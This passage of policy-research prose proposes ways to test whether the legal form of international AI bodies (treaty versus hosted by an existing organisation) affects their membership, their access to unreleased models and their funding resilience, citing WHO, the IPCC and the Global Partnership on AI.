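If the support of a few states matters more than legal form, bodies with similar tasks should gain and lose the same members whether or not they have a treaty. The American departures from WHO, which has a treaty, and the IPCC, which does not, are consistent with this, but the two bodies work on different subjects. A clearer test would be to sound out the American and Chinese governments on two versions of the same evaluation work, one hosted by an existing organisation and one with its own treaty. If each government gave the same answer to both, supporters of either form would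 lose their main argument about membership.

The Global Partnership on AI is the best evidence that the choice of host can affect who joins, because the United States joined only once the OECD was to host it. The US government also had other reasons to join, so the choice of host may explain only part of its decision.

Access would be the best test of how much a body's form matters. Researchers could list every request by an outside body to examine an unreleased model, along with the body's form, the position of the developer's home government and the result. If developers usually agreed when their own government supported the request and refused when it did not, form would explain little. A treaty inspectorate that kept its access after the host government turned against it would be strong evidence that form matters.

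Researchers could compare all the international bodies that lost American funding in 2025 and 2026. They would need to allow for how much each had received from the United States, or they might blame a programme's form for losses caused by its dependence on American money. If bodies with compulsory dues still lost fewer staff, treaty funding would have an advantage. If the losses were about equal, the deciding factor would be whether a few other governments were willing to pay more.
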